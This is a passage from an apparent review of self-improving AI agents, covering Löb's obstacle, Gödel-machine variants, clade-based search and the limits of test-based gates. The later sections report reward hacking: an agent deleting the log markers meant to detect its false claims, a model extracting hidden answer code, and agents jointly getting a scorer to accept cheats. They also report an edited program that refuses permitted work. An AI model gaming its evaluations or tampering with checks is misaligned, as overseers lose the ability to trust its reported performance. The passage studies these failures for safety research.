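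Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore attached to the nth set of axioms the condition that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a slightly weaker set theory than ZFC. An agent can check this for any particular n, so it can approve its successor. It cannot prove the condition for all n, which blocks the renumbering. However, with Peano arithmetic as the base, the first system proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which few mathematicians believe.

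Their other construction uses an unspecified number k. If k is above zero and a successor proves a statement about k, the agent may accept the same statement about k − 1. For example, if the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the agent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Every ordinary value of k is consistent with the axioms, but the agent knows nothing about k, and it is unclear what k would represent in a real system.

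*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes the rule for when an agent may act. It begins with an agent that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same proof system. If the assistant reports only that it has proved a statement A, the agent cannot conclude A. The agent has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. This may be impossible if the proof is extremely long.

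Weaver adds the notion of an assertible statement, one with a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no axiom that assertible statements are true, so it avoids Löb's theorem. The agent may then treat "A is assertible" as permission to do whatever A would permit, so the assistant's report is enough for the agent to act.

This requires a restricted logic that does not always allow "either A or not A" for statements about assertibility. The starting axioms also have to be true, not just consistent. Weaver gives a consistent set of axioms from which his system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible, and an agent using these axioms could justify any action.

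Letting a successor act is harder, because the agent has to endorse all the successor's later judgements. Weaver's solution weakens what each agent must prove before it acts. The first agent proves that it is assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on) that an action achieves the goal, rather than proving that the action achieves it. Each later agent needs one layer fewer than the one before, and the series continues forever. An ordinary whole number would eventually reach zero, so the numbers of layers are "nonstandard" numbers, which Weaver suggests picturing as unspecified and very large. He doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed.

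A 2013 result by Fallenstein comes closer to what is needed for a gate. It gives an endless sequence of proof systems that prove only true statements. Each system can prove that the next is right about Π₁ statements, which a program can always refute if they are false but cannot always confirm if they are true, such as "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world before t". Fallenstein and Soares show that "this action yields at least as much discounted reward as the fallback" is also Π₁ if a program can calculate the expected rewards. An agent could therefore approve an unlimited series of successors, each of which compares its own options in this way. The result does not cover the claim that someone will eventually press a button, because that claim is Σ₁.

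These arguments still depend on facts about the environment. The agent must be able to prove that its action installs the intended successor and that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) provide a suitable environment if they have a specific structure. A language-model agent serving customers has no comparable formal model of its surroundings.

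### Using probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and is accurate to within any positive margin. This "probabilistic reflection" avoids the contradiction that complete accuracy would cause. But no practical computer could run the system, and Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form.

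Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. Roughly, no strategy that a computer can carry out quickly should be able to win unlimited money by betting at those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Demski's 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on this method. Logical induction's main guarantees concern the long run, and its early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent that has to decide early about an irreversible rewrite cannot rely on them.

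Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for tiling results without proof systems. They say one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on outward behaviour. Every self-modifying plan then has a counterpart that behaves identically without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because there is no later decision for the agent to trust.

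They therefore turn to an agent that chooses one response at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it chooses red now, so it would have a reason to modify itself. Their main theorem assumes that such problems do not arise. The agent needs to know only that the same decision rule will produce its later choice, not what that choice will be, so the result respects the Vingean principle.

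The other assumptions are strong. The agent must value a future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not force another self-modification, which excludes the long chains of rewrites that self-improvement would involve. The theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change itself. It does not help the agent recognise a better successor, because in the theorem's model the agent can already produce any outward behaviour without modifying itself.

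*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an article on a personal website, weakens the assumption about future choices by allowing an error ε. The conclusion then has the same error. If the agent may underestimate its future choice by up to three points, the theorem shows only that no self-modification looks more than three points better than the best alternative. According to the article, this does not guarantee tiling, because the error would have to shrink to zero for all relevant self-modifications at once as the agent learned. Demski and colleagues add that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change is good, because it never observes all the consequences in a finite time.

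### Whether the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher, and the rewritten searcher then decides on later rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares argue that Steunebrink was right to see Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle, for two reasons. If the rewritten searcher uses the same axioms to approve later rewrites, the machine cannot prove that those rewrites will be good. The machine also has trouble evaluating the option of keeping its present software, because it cannot rule out that its axioms are contradictory. If they were, the present searcher could "prove" anything and might by luck adopt the best possible behaviour. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can never prove a rewritten searcher strictly better than the present one.

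One possible reply is that Schmidhuber's target theorem compares two utilities and contains no claim about whether any proof system is sound. In his lever example, nothing the searcher might later adopt can earn more than the lever's maximum reward, and the machine loses reward while the set-up phase continues. The machine can therefore prove that pressing the lever is strictly better without trusting its own axioms. This shows that Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion is too broad.

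Their argument does apply to Schmidhuber's other example, a faster subroutine in the proof searcher. A faster searcher finds future rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are improvements. The natural short proof that they are would rely on the general claim that whatever the searcher proves is true, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

The obstacle rules out a general argument for trusting the new searcher, but a longer proof of the target theorem may still exist. It would take the form of the finite calculation described earlier for discounted rewards in a known environment, and would have to include every proof that either version finds before the remaining rewards stop mattering. This calculation would usually be far too long to carry out, and it violates the Vingean principle because it traces the successor's future.

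Schmidhuber assumes that the machine's axioms are sound when he proves his global optimality theorem. The machine cannot prove this from the same axioms, so the theorem does not settle whether an agent can prove its successor trustworthy.

### One fixed checker

An agent can avoid the obstacle if a single checker, which no version may rewrite, examines each proof when it arrives. The checker then never has to accept a statement just because another program claims to have proved it. The verified-compiler proposal takes this approach. Weaver suggests a similar one, in which a successor may prove theorems but not act, and notes that for a self-modifying machine this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators* also favoured research that keeps some "fixed meta level" while the system beneath it becomes powerful.

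A fixed checker allows any number of updates without weakening the proof system. If people trust the axioms and the checker, they can conclude by induction that every installed version will have the required property. The airline agent could therefore keep its rule against cancelling without a logged confirmation through every update, even if a new version reasons badly.

The arrangement leaves several things uncertified:

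- **The value of later updates.** The agent cannot use the same axioms to prove in general that every change the checker will accept is an improvement. In the first section's example, change B was worth adopting mainly because of the changes that would follow it. The checker could confirm that B has a required property, but a proof of B's full value would have to cover those later changes.
- **Judgements that the successor makes itself.** If a new version may act on its own conclusions without submitting proofs, its good behaviour depends on those conclusions being true, and the obstacle returns.
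- **A stronger proof system.** The agent can replace the checker with a faster one if it proves that both accept exactly the same proofs, because this is an ordinary claim about two programs. It cannot show in this way that additional axioms are true.
- **Claims without a usable proof.** Like any gate that requires proofs, the checker rejects these even when they are true.

These gaps matter little for narrow safety properties, where a fixed checker seems the better choice. They matter much more when a gate has to estimate a change's expected future utility, because much of that utility may come from what later versions decide.

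### What would settle the question

A positive answer would be a design that a computer can run, that avoids the procrastination paradox, and that lets each agent approve an unlimited series of successors without predicting their decisions or giving them weaker proof systems. Fallenstein's sequence achieves part of this for Π₁ statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that additional conditions on logical induction would yield a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved it. A negative answer would be a theorem that no such design exists under assumptions that real agents have to satisfy.

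The question about the Gödel machine allows a narrower test. Someone would have to write down the machine's axioms and prove that a particular better searcher raises expected utility, in a proof much shorter than a simulation of the searcher's behavior. A theorem that any proof of such a claim must be about as long as the simulation would instead confirm that the obstacle makes this kind of self-improvement impractical.

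## Whether test scores predict future utility

An agent that cannot prove how well its successors will perform can try to predict this from test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on such a prediction when it favours high-scoring agents as parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this can mislead a search because a lower-scoring agent may lead to better descendants, as change B does in the first section's example. Their system therefore judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform.

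### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is a common ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade is the agent itself plus every version that descends from it. Wang and colleagues define clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected utility of the best agent in the clade when the search budget runs out:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in the final clade of a ]

U(a′) is the success rate of agent a′ on the benchmark, and E averages over all the ways the search could continue. This version of the definition assumes that the system can identify the best agent at the end. In the first section's example, B's CMP is 70% and A's is 62%, if enough rounds remain for both lines to reach their ceilings.

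Wang and colleagues prove that an oracle for CMP is enough to act as a Gödel machine in a simplified setting. They make four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it removes from Schmidhuber's problem |
|---|---|
| Only the final agent's utility counts | Reward and damage before the search ends |
| An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events | A single life in a changing world, where some actions are irreversible |
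| Proofs use none of the budget | The cost of the time spent looking for a proof |
| Every self-modification uses one unit of the budget | Differences in cost, including the benefit of a successor that makes changes faster |

Their appendix adds that the machine knows the utility function and that the budget is finite and known.

In the proof, the machine compares a parent with its child at each step, keeps one and permanently discards the other. Every agent it can still reach belongs to the kept agent's clade, so the kept agent's CMP equals the expected final utility of keeping it. The machine keeps the agent with the higher CMP, or the parent if they tie, which is the choice a proof of higher utility would justify.

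The theorem depends almost entirely on the oracle, whose answer already includes the effect of every later change. The first assumption can also reverse the decision. With 20 rounds to run, the agent in the example should choose A if each round's score counts, but B if only the final score does. An airline's agent serves customers the whole time, so the final score is the wrong quantity for it to optimise.

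This oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. If the budget is finite, every task has a time limit and the language model's output probabilities are known, a program could in principle calculate CMP by going through every possible search. That would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate CMP instead.

### How the estimate guides the search

Their estimate pools the test results of every agent in the clade so far:

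estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent P solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 2 of 10 and 3 of 10. P's clade, which is P and its children, has solved 11 of 30 tasks, so P's estimate is 37%. Agent Q solves 4 of 10, but its children solve 6 of 10 and 14 of 20, so its clade has solved 24 of 40 and Q's estimate is 60%. A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour P, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours Q.

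At each step, the system either creates a new agent or tests an existing one:

1. It creates an agent if the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of test runs so far. By this rule, 800 runs allow about 55 agents.
2. To choose the parent, it draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the agent's clade estimate. The distribution is narrower for clades with more results. The agent with the highest number rewrites itself.
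3. To choose which agent to test, it makes a similar draw based on each agent's own results, and gives the winner one more task. Good agents therefore get more tests, which moves the clade's average towards its best members.
4. As the budget runs out, all the distributions narrow, and the system concentrates on the leaders.

The estimate still differs from CMP, because it averages what descendants have done, while CMP concerns the best that any of them will do. It is also little use to a gate judging a new candidate, because the estimate for an agent without descendants is just its own test score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests whether an agent has potential by building on it, which is safe only if the system can abandon what it builds.

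### What the correlations show

Wang and colleagues used completed searches to measure how well each method predicts an agent's later success, which they defined as the score of its best descendant. They correlated this score with the number each method uses to choose parents. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that number is the agent's own score. For the clade estimate, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, because these would have revealed much of the score being predicted. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more test runs.

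| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

All the correlations are positive, so an agent's own score carries some information about its descendants. If both quantities follow bell curves, choosing the higher scorer of two random agents picks the one with the better descendants about 59% of the time at a correlation of 0.274, about 65% at 0.444 and about 78% at 0.778.

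The clade estimate's advantage is less certain than it appears from the weighted figures. On SWE-bench, its unweighted correlation is 0.512, against 0.444 and 0.406. Even with 55 independent agents, the 95% confidence interval around 0.512 would run from about 0.29 to 0.68, which includes both of the other values. Agents in one tree are also not independent, since a parent and its child often share the same best descendant.

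The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimates are also partly self-fulfilling. Its search gives more descendants to agents with high estimates, and an agent with more descendants has more chances of producing a high-scoring one.

Noise in the test scores might also explain the low correlations for the other methods. An agent whose true success rate is 50% will typically score about six percentage points above or below that on a test of 60 tasks. More precise scores might predict later success much better, so we cannot tell from these correlations how much of the problem is a real mismatch between present skill and potential.

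The final scores are too close to settle the question. Starting from 40% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, or 34 tasks against 32. On Polyglot they reached 30.5% and 27.1%. The reported Polyglot percentages all match whole numbers of tasks out of 59, so that gap is probably also two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used much less computing time on SWE-bench, 517 allocated CPU-hours against 1,231, but part of the difference comes from running tests and rewrites in parallel.

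A longer search of 8,000 test runs on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. In the conference version of the paper, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) also report a score of 27.0% on the newer SWE-Bench-Live Lite, compared with 24.7% for the best earlier entry. These are good signs that the agent really improved. However, Wang and colleagues did not run a score-guided search of the same length, so the gains may not be due to the clade estimate.

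### Later tests of the idea

The 12-run experiment by Darzi and colleagues provides a comparison with more repeats. They try to predict an edit's score before running the edited agent, which the clade estimate cannot do. Their method converts the text of the edit into eight numbers and combines these with the parent's score in a linear formula. Each run first fits the formula to 96 edits with measured scores. The table gives average success rates on unseen tasks:

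| Model and benchmark | Choice by parent's score | Huxley-Gödel rule | Choice by predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 84.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 23.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 60.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

The Huxley-Gödel rule beat choosing by the parent's score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. Every method had the same number of test runs, but the two that fit a formula used most of theirs on the 96 edits. They then tried 24 new agents per run, while the Huxley-Gödel rule tried 144 or 176, so its advantage may come from more attempts.

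The predictions were weak, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34 on held-out edits, but they still helped. When all eight proposed edits came from the same parent, choosing by predicted score beat taking the earliest proposal by 1.7 to 3.0 points. The lead over the Huxley-Gödel rule is less certain. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it was 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to 4.7. The formula also predicts only the edited agent's own score, so it reduces the testing needed to estimate that score but doesn't predict how well the agent's descendants will perform.

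Liu and colleagues kept the Huxley-Gödel rule for choosing parents but gave the agents better evidence for each edit. Their system scored 15 points higher than the original on Polyglot, a far larger gap than any in the table above. How well agents edit may therefore matter more than which agent is chosen as the parent.

Srikanth and colleagues directly tested whether a better research agent is also a better improver. In their "ignition test", the agent from step 47 of their search and the human-engineered agent each directed three new searches of 50 steps. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports average final grades of 0.780 and 0.782 for the two groups. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive and say that running enough repeats for a firm answer would cost too much. The audit also describes STOP, a system that rewrites its own improvement program. Later versions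 of that program did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so an improver's value can depend on the model that runs it.

### A score that rises while the agent gets worse

A precise test score can rise while the true score falls, as in the chain of updates by Moser and colleagues mentioned earlier. The chain can have any number k of updates and uses 2k tasks, so k = 3 gives six tasks. The gate's time-limited score counts only right answers that arrive within the time limit, whereas the true score also counts late ones.

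| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late | 0 | 6 |
| Update 1 | Fast | Late | Late | Late | Late | Wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Update 2 | Fast | Fast | Late | Late | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | Fast | Fast | Fast | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one late answer fast and another late answer wrong. A gate that measures the timed score perfectly accepts all three updates, because the test gives no credit for late answers, so getting one wrong doesn't lower the score. No program in the chain consults the gate or tries to deceive it. An agent that learned to handle simple bookings quickly while giving up on complicated ones would show the same pattern.

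Moser and colleagues recommend running the short test every round and a longer one occasionally. Suppose the operator runs the long test after the third update. The original version scores 6 and the current one scores 3, so the operator can restore the original if the system has kept it. Comparing the current version only with the one before it would reveal a loss of one task instead of three. If a long test takes ten times as long as a short one and runs every ten rounds, it doubles the total testing time.

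The longer limit must exceed the time the late answers take. For any fixed limit, someone could build the same chain with delays that exceed it. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of long tests.

### Small errors of judgement

Discounting future reward can also hide a large loss. Everitt and colleagues assumed that a realistic agent always chooses the best action, and proved that it keeps behaving optimally by its original goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the agent choose a plan whose expected discounted utility is up to ε below the best available.

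With a reward between 0 and 1 per round and a discount factor γ, the expected loss from round t onwards can be as large as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

A loss of δ in round t reduces today's value by only γ^(t−1)·δ, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today may install a successor that loses ε/γ^(t−1) in round t. The second term is the most that any agent could lose.

Suppose γ is again 0.99 and ε is half a point. The possible loss is 1.4 points by round 101, 10 points by round 301, and the maximum of 100 points by round 529. If the agent could not modify itself and made errors of at most half a point in every situation, its loss would never exceed half a point.

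Tětek and colleagues find no such growth when the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per round, it loses at most 2 points in this example, however often it rewrites itself. But the loss can still be large from the start. If its predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.01, their upper bound on the loss is 99.5 points, and they show that the worst case is at least half of that.

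These are worst cases for an agent with unlimited power to modify itself and no human correction, so they do not predict what a typical agent would do. But they expose a weakness in the gate described earlier that calculates 528 rounds of discounted reward. A candidate that leads by one point over those rounds and earns nothing afterward would pass, and the discounted utility function would count this as the correct result. Designers who discount only to make the calculation manageable should check separately how candidates do in the distant future.

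### When the rules change after the test

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) studies test results that were correct at first but later became outdated. In one of its tasks, a program must check a user's permission before every protected action, and language models edit the program to make it run more efficiently. One edit, which passes every test, stores the check's result and repeats the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes.

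The researchers then add delegated permissions, which someone else can withdraw without changing that number. The edited program keeps acting on withdrawn permissions, but the original is still safe because it checks every time.

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 such histories with three language models as editors. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. Zhang and colleagues designed the new rule to break this kind of shortcut, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

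In another 48 histories, they used archive and selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the system relied on its stored scores, it kept running an unsafe program in 22 histories, although the archive in each of those histories contained a correct one. After it retested the archive under the new rules and continued the search, it ran no unsafe programs on the original set of tests and 3 on an independent set.

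When the system retested only the program chosen as the next parent, all 22 unsafe programs in the 72 histories kept running. Retesting the program chosen to run reduced that number to zero on the original tests and two on the independent ones.

If the incumbent and all the new candidates fail the gate, a rule that keeps the incumbent leaves a program running that is known to be unsafe. This happened in 14 of 84 direct comparisons, and restoring the original program made the system safe in all 14. After the rules change, however, an old version needs a fresh test before it can serve as a fallback, and the system should pause if no version passes.

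Self-improvement was still beneficial with these protections in place. In the main experiment, systems that tested every program fully, or that returned to an older version which passed current tests, ended with correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43%, excluding the cost of testing.

### When the tests are wrong

An audit of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI published in February 2026 gives reason to doubt the benchmark's scores, which the searches above mostly take as correct. The Decoder describes the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

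An agent that scores above about 84% must therefore have passed some tasks with faulty tests. It may have guessed what the test checked for or remembered the published solution, and neither would help a user with a new problem. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If a search ranks two agents whose scores differ by two tasks out of 60, a few faulty tests could reverse the order.

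Statistical corrections do not fix contaminated benchmarks or faulty tests. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) offers a method for agents that reuse one benchmark many times, and it accounts for every sequence of decisions the results could have led to. Its guarantee assumes that the tasks are a fresh sample, independent of everything that shaped the search. A benchmark already in the model's training data does not meet that condition. The method also measures improvement by the benchmark's own scoring, so a faulty test counts the same as a sound one.

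### An experiment that would settle it

Existing search records cannot show how well cheap scores predict later success, because the searches gave more descendants to the agents they already favoured. A better experiment would give every agent the same chance:

1. Choose 50 agents at random from an archive, regardless of their scores. Record each agent's cheap score and any other prediction under study, and then measure the agent precisely on 200 fresh tasks.
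2. Start five separate searches from each agent, with the same language model, the same rule for choosing parents and a budget of 100 test runs.
3. Test the final agent from each search on another 200 fresh tasks, with people checking the tests and with a longer time limit than the search used.
4. Correlate each prediction with the average result of the five searches.

Equal budgets would remove the advantage of large clades, and five repeats would reduce the effect of luck. The precise measurement in the first step would show whether cheap scores fail because they are noisy or because current skill predicts potential poorly. The experiment needs 85,000 test runs, which would cost about $500,000 at the price paid for the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests. By the standard formula, about 50 agents per method are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.444 from one of 0.778, but distinguishing 0.444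 from 0.512 would take about 2,000 per method.

A higher final score could still come from a better starting point rather than greater skill at making improvements. To separate the two, Lu proposes comparing old and new improvers from the same starting point, as mentioned in the first section, and plotting their improvement on unseen tasks against test runs, tokens and computing time. A control run would keep the improver frozen while the search continues, to show how much of the improvement comes from extra search alone. *Hyperagents* (2026) already uses a related measure, in which a fixed improver produces several new agents, validation tasks select the best one, and separate test tasks score it.

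If even precise scores correlated at only about 0.4 with later success, more accurate benchmarks would be of limited use for choosing parents. Designers would do better to keep lower-scoring agents in the archive and build on some of them. If precise scores predicted later success well and scores from small tests did not, designers would do better to spend their money on larger tests.

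## What happens when the agent can influence its own tests

Tests can be noisy or faulty regardless of what the agent does. An agent that can influence its tests creates further problems. It might write the tests itself, learn what scores well on someone else's tests, or change the evaluator (the program that scores the tests).

### Tests the agent writes itself

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* reports an experiment in which language models wrote programs to play five Atari video games. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the model saw the results of its own tests and could rewrite the program and the tests. The researchers separately measured how well each program played in hidden games with slightly different conditions, such as a console that sometimes repeated the previous action.

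Seven models each produced a final program for each of the five games, 35 in total. All 35 scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on the model's own tests in every game, yet its Pong program lost every hidden game 21–0 and its Seaquest program scored nothing.

Some models never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, the hidden score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program's pass rate on the model's own tests stayed near 100% throughout. This mismatch can occur without intent to cheat, because a program will pass a test based on the same mistaken assumptions.

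Stricter rules for the models' tests did not solve the problem. One rule allowed only edits that strengthened the tests, and another required the program to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, for four of six models, each rule led to lower hidden scores than no rule.

A sealed audit worked better. It ran the old and new programs on its own hidden games and rejected the new program if that program did clearly worse. The model learned only whether the audit had accepted its program. In Breakout, all six models ended with higher scores than they had without a gate. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 7.9 without a gate and 30.0 with the audit, close to the human reference score of 30.5.

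Much of this gain may come from being able to restore an earlier program rather than from the audit's independence. In a smaller comparison, four models each made the same number of proposals under every gate. The average final score was 7.7 with no gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit. A gate that used the model's own tests, and kept the old program when a new one failed them, averaged 13.9, achieving about 80% of the sealed audit's improvement over no gate.

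The audit also made mistakes. In a longer run, it approved a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the separate hidden score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the agent never regained its earlier hidden score.

The researchers also give a general limit for gates that use only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a harmless change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Let TV be the largest difference between the probabilities of any given result for harmless and harmful changes. Then

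α + β ≥ 1 − TV

If the total variation distance between the test results of harmful and beneficial changes is 0.2, the rate of accepting harmful changes and the rate of rejecting beneficial ones add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The same bound applies to evidence from outside the agent, so an independent test is useful only if harmful changes tend to do worse on it.

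Self-criticism is a simpler case, in which the model's opinion of its last answer replaces the test. For *The Mirror Loop*, the experiment mentioned in the first section, DeVilling (2025) asked three small language models to improve their own answers. The amount of text that changed per round fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy in arithmetic and programming stayed level or declined slightly. In other runs, a single outside check raised the amount of change by 28%.

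More change in the text does not mean a better answer. DeVilling also told the models not to add new information except during the outside check, and this instruction alone would reduce the changes. Chen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Huang and colleagues, who found that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make their answers worse. Models seem to correct themselves better without help when they can check their answers against an explicit constraint.

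### Tests the agent learns to beat

An agent can also cheat on tests that it did not write. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had used tools. They used markers in the agent's log to detect these claims. One agent removed the code that logged the markers and got a high score without solving the problem. Such cheating was more common when the researchers did not hide the checking functions.

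Hiding the functions helped, but the agent could still change the log that the scoring program relied on, so it did not need to change the program itself.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found in June how much cheating can distort a score. It was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating it detects:

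| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The usual rule may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. The rule may also overstate the model's ability, because undetected cheating still counts as success. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication.

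A self-improving agent that chose successors by METR's usual rule would favour versions whose cheating escapes detection, although GPT-5.6 Sol was not rewriting itself in these tests. METR has a similar worry about training, and would suspect that future models showing much less misbehaviour had learned to hide it.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that the agents worked together for days to get a scorer to accept cheats. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

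### Evaluators that improve with the agent

Chen and colleagues see the greatest safety risk in systems that improve without human review and can modify their own evaluators. People still have a reason to build them, because a fixed evaluator stops being useful once the agent learns to satisfy it. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, researcher Alex Iacob says a fixed test limits how far the agent can improve.

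Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to raise that ceiling by improving the evaluator too. Their system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine and works in stages called epochs:

1. During an epoch, a frozen evaluator, such as a language model that reviews scientific papers, scores all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. For reviewers, the anchor is a set of papers with known decisions to accept or reject them.
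3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the evaluator only if it has a higher score on the anchor, after an allowance for uncertainty.
4. The system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, and the next epoch begins.

The system can rewrite its agents, its evaluators and the part that proposes changes, but not the anchor or the scoring software.

One of their experiments shows why a fixed evaluator can be a problem. With a fixed reviewer, the paper-writing agent ended with all 75 of its validation papers accepted. The next table compares the full system with a search that kept its evaluator fixed:

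| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 programming tasks | 75.0% solved | 82.1% solved | The benchmark's tests |
| Polyglot, 166 programming tasks | 69.9% solved | 71.7% solved | The benchmark's tests |
| Writing 100 scientific papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four automated reviewers |
| Proving 20 olympiad problems | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three automated graders |

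The programming gaps amount to two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, so both could be luck. The gain in paper writing is much larger. One of the four reviewers came from the same run as the winning writer, but excluding that reviewer still leaves a gain from about 26% to 44%. Finding the best writer took about five times as much computation as the fixed-evaluator search, though another writer reached 38.8% with nearly the same computation as that search. No human experts judged the papers. In proof writing, the score without the system's own grader was 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of a system designed by people.

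On DeepSWE, the reviewers' verdicts probably did little to produce the winning agent. The system created that agent after only three of its 11 reviewer replacements. In Iacob and colleagues' records of seven reviewers, the first six accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The last one accepted only 21% of those, but also only 35% of the patches that passed.

### What is guaranteed from one epoch to the next

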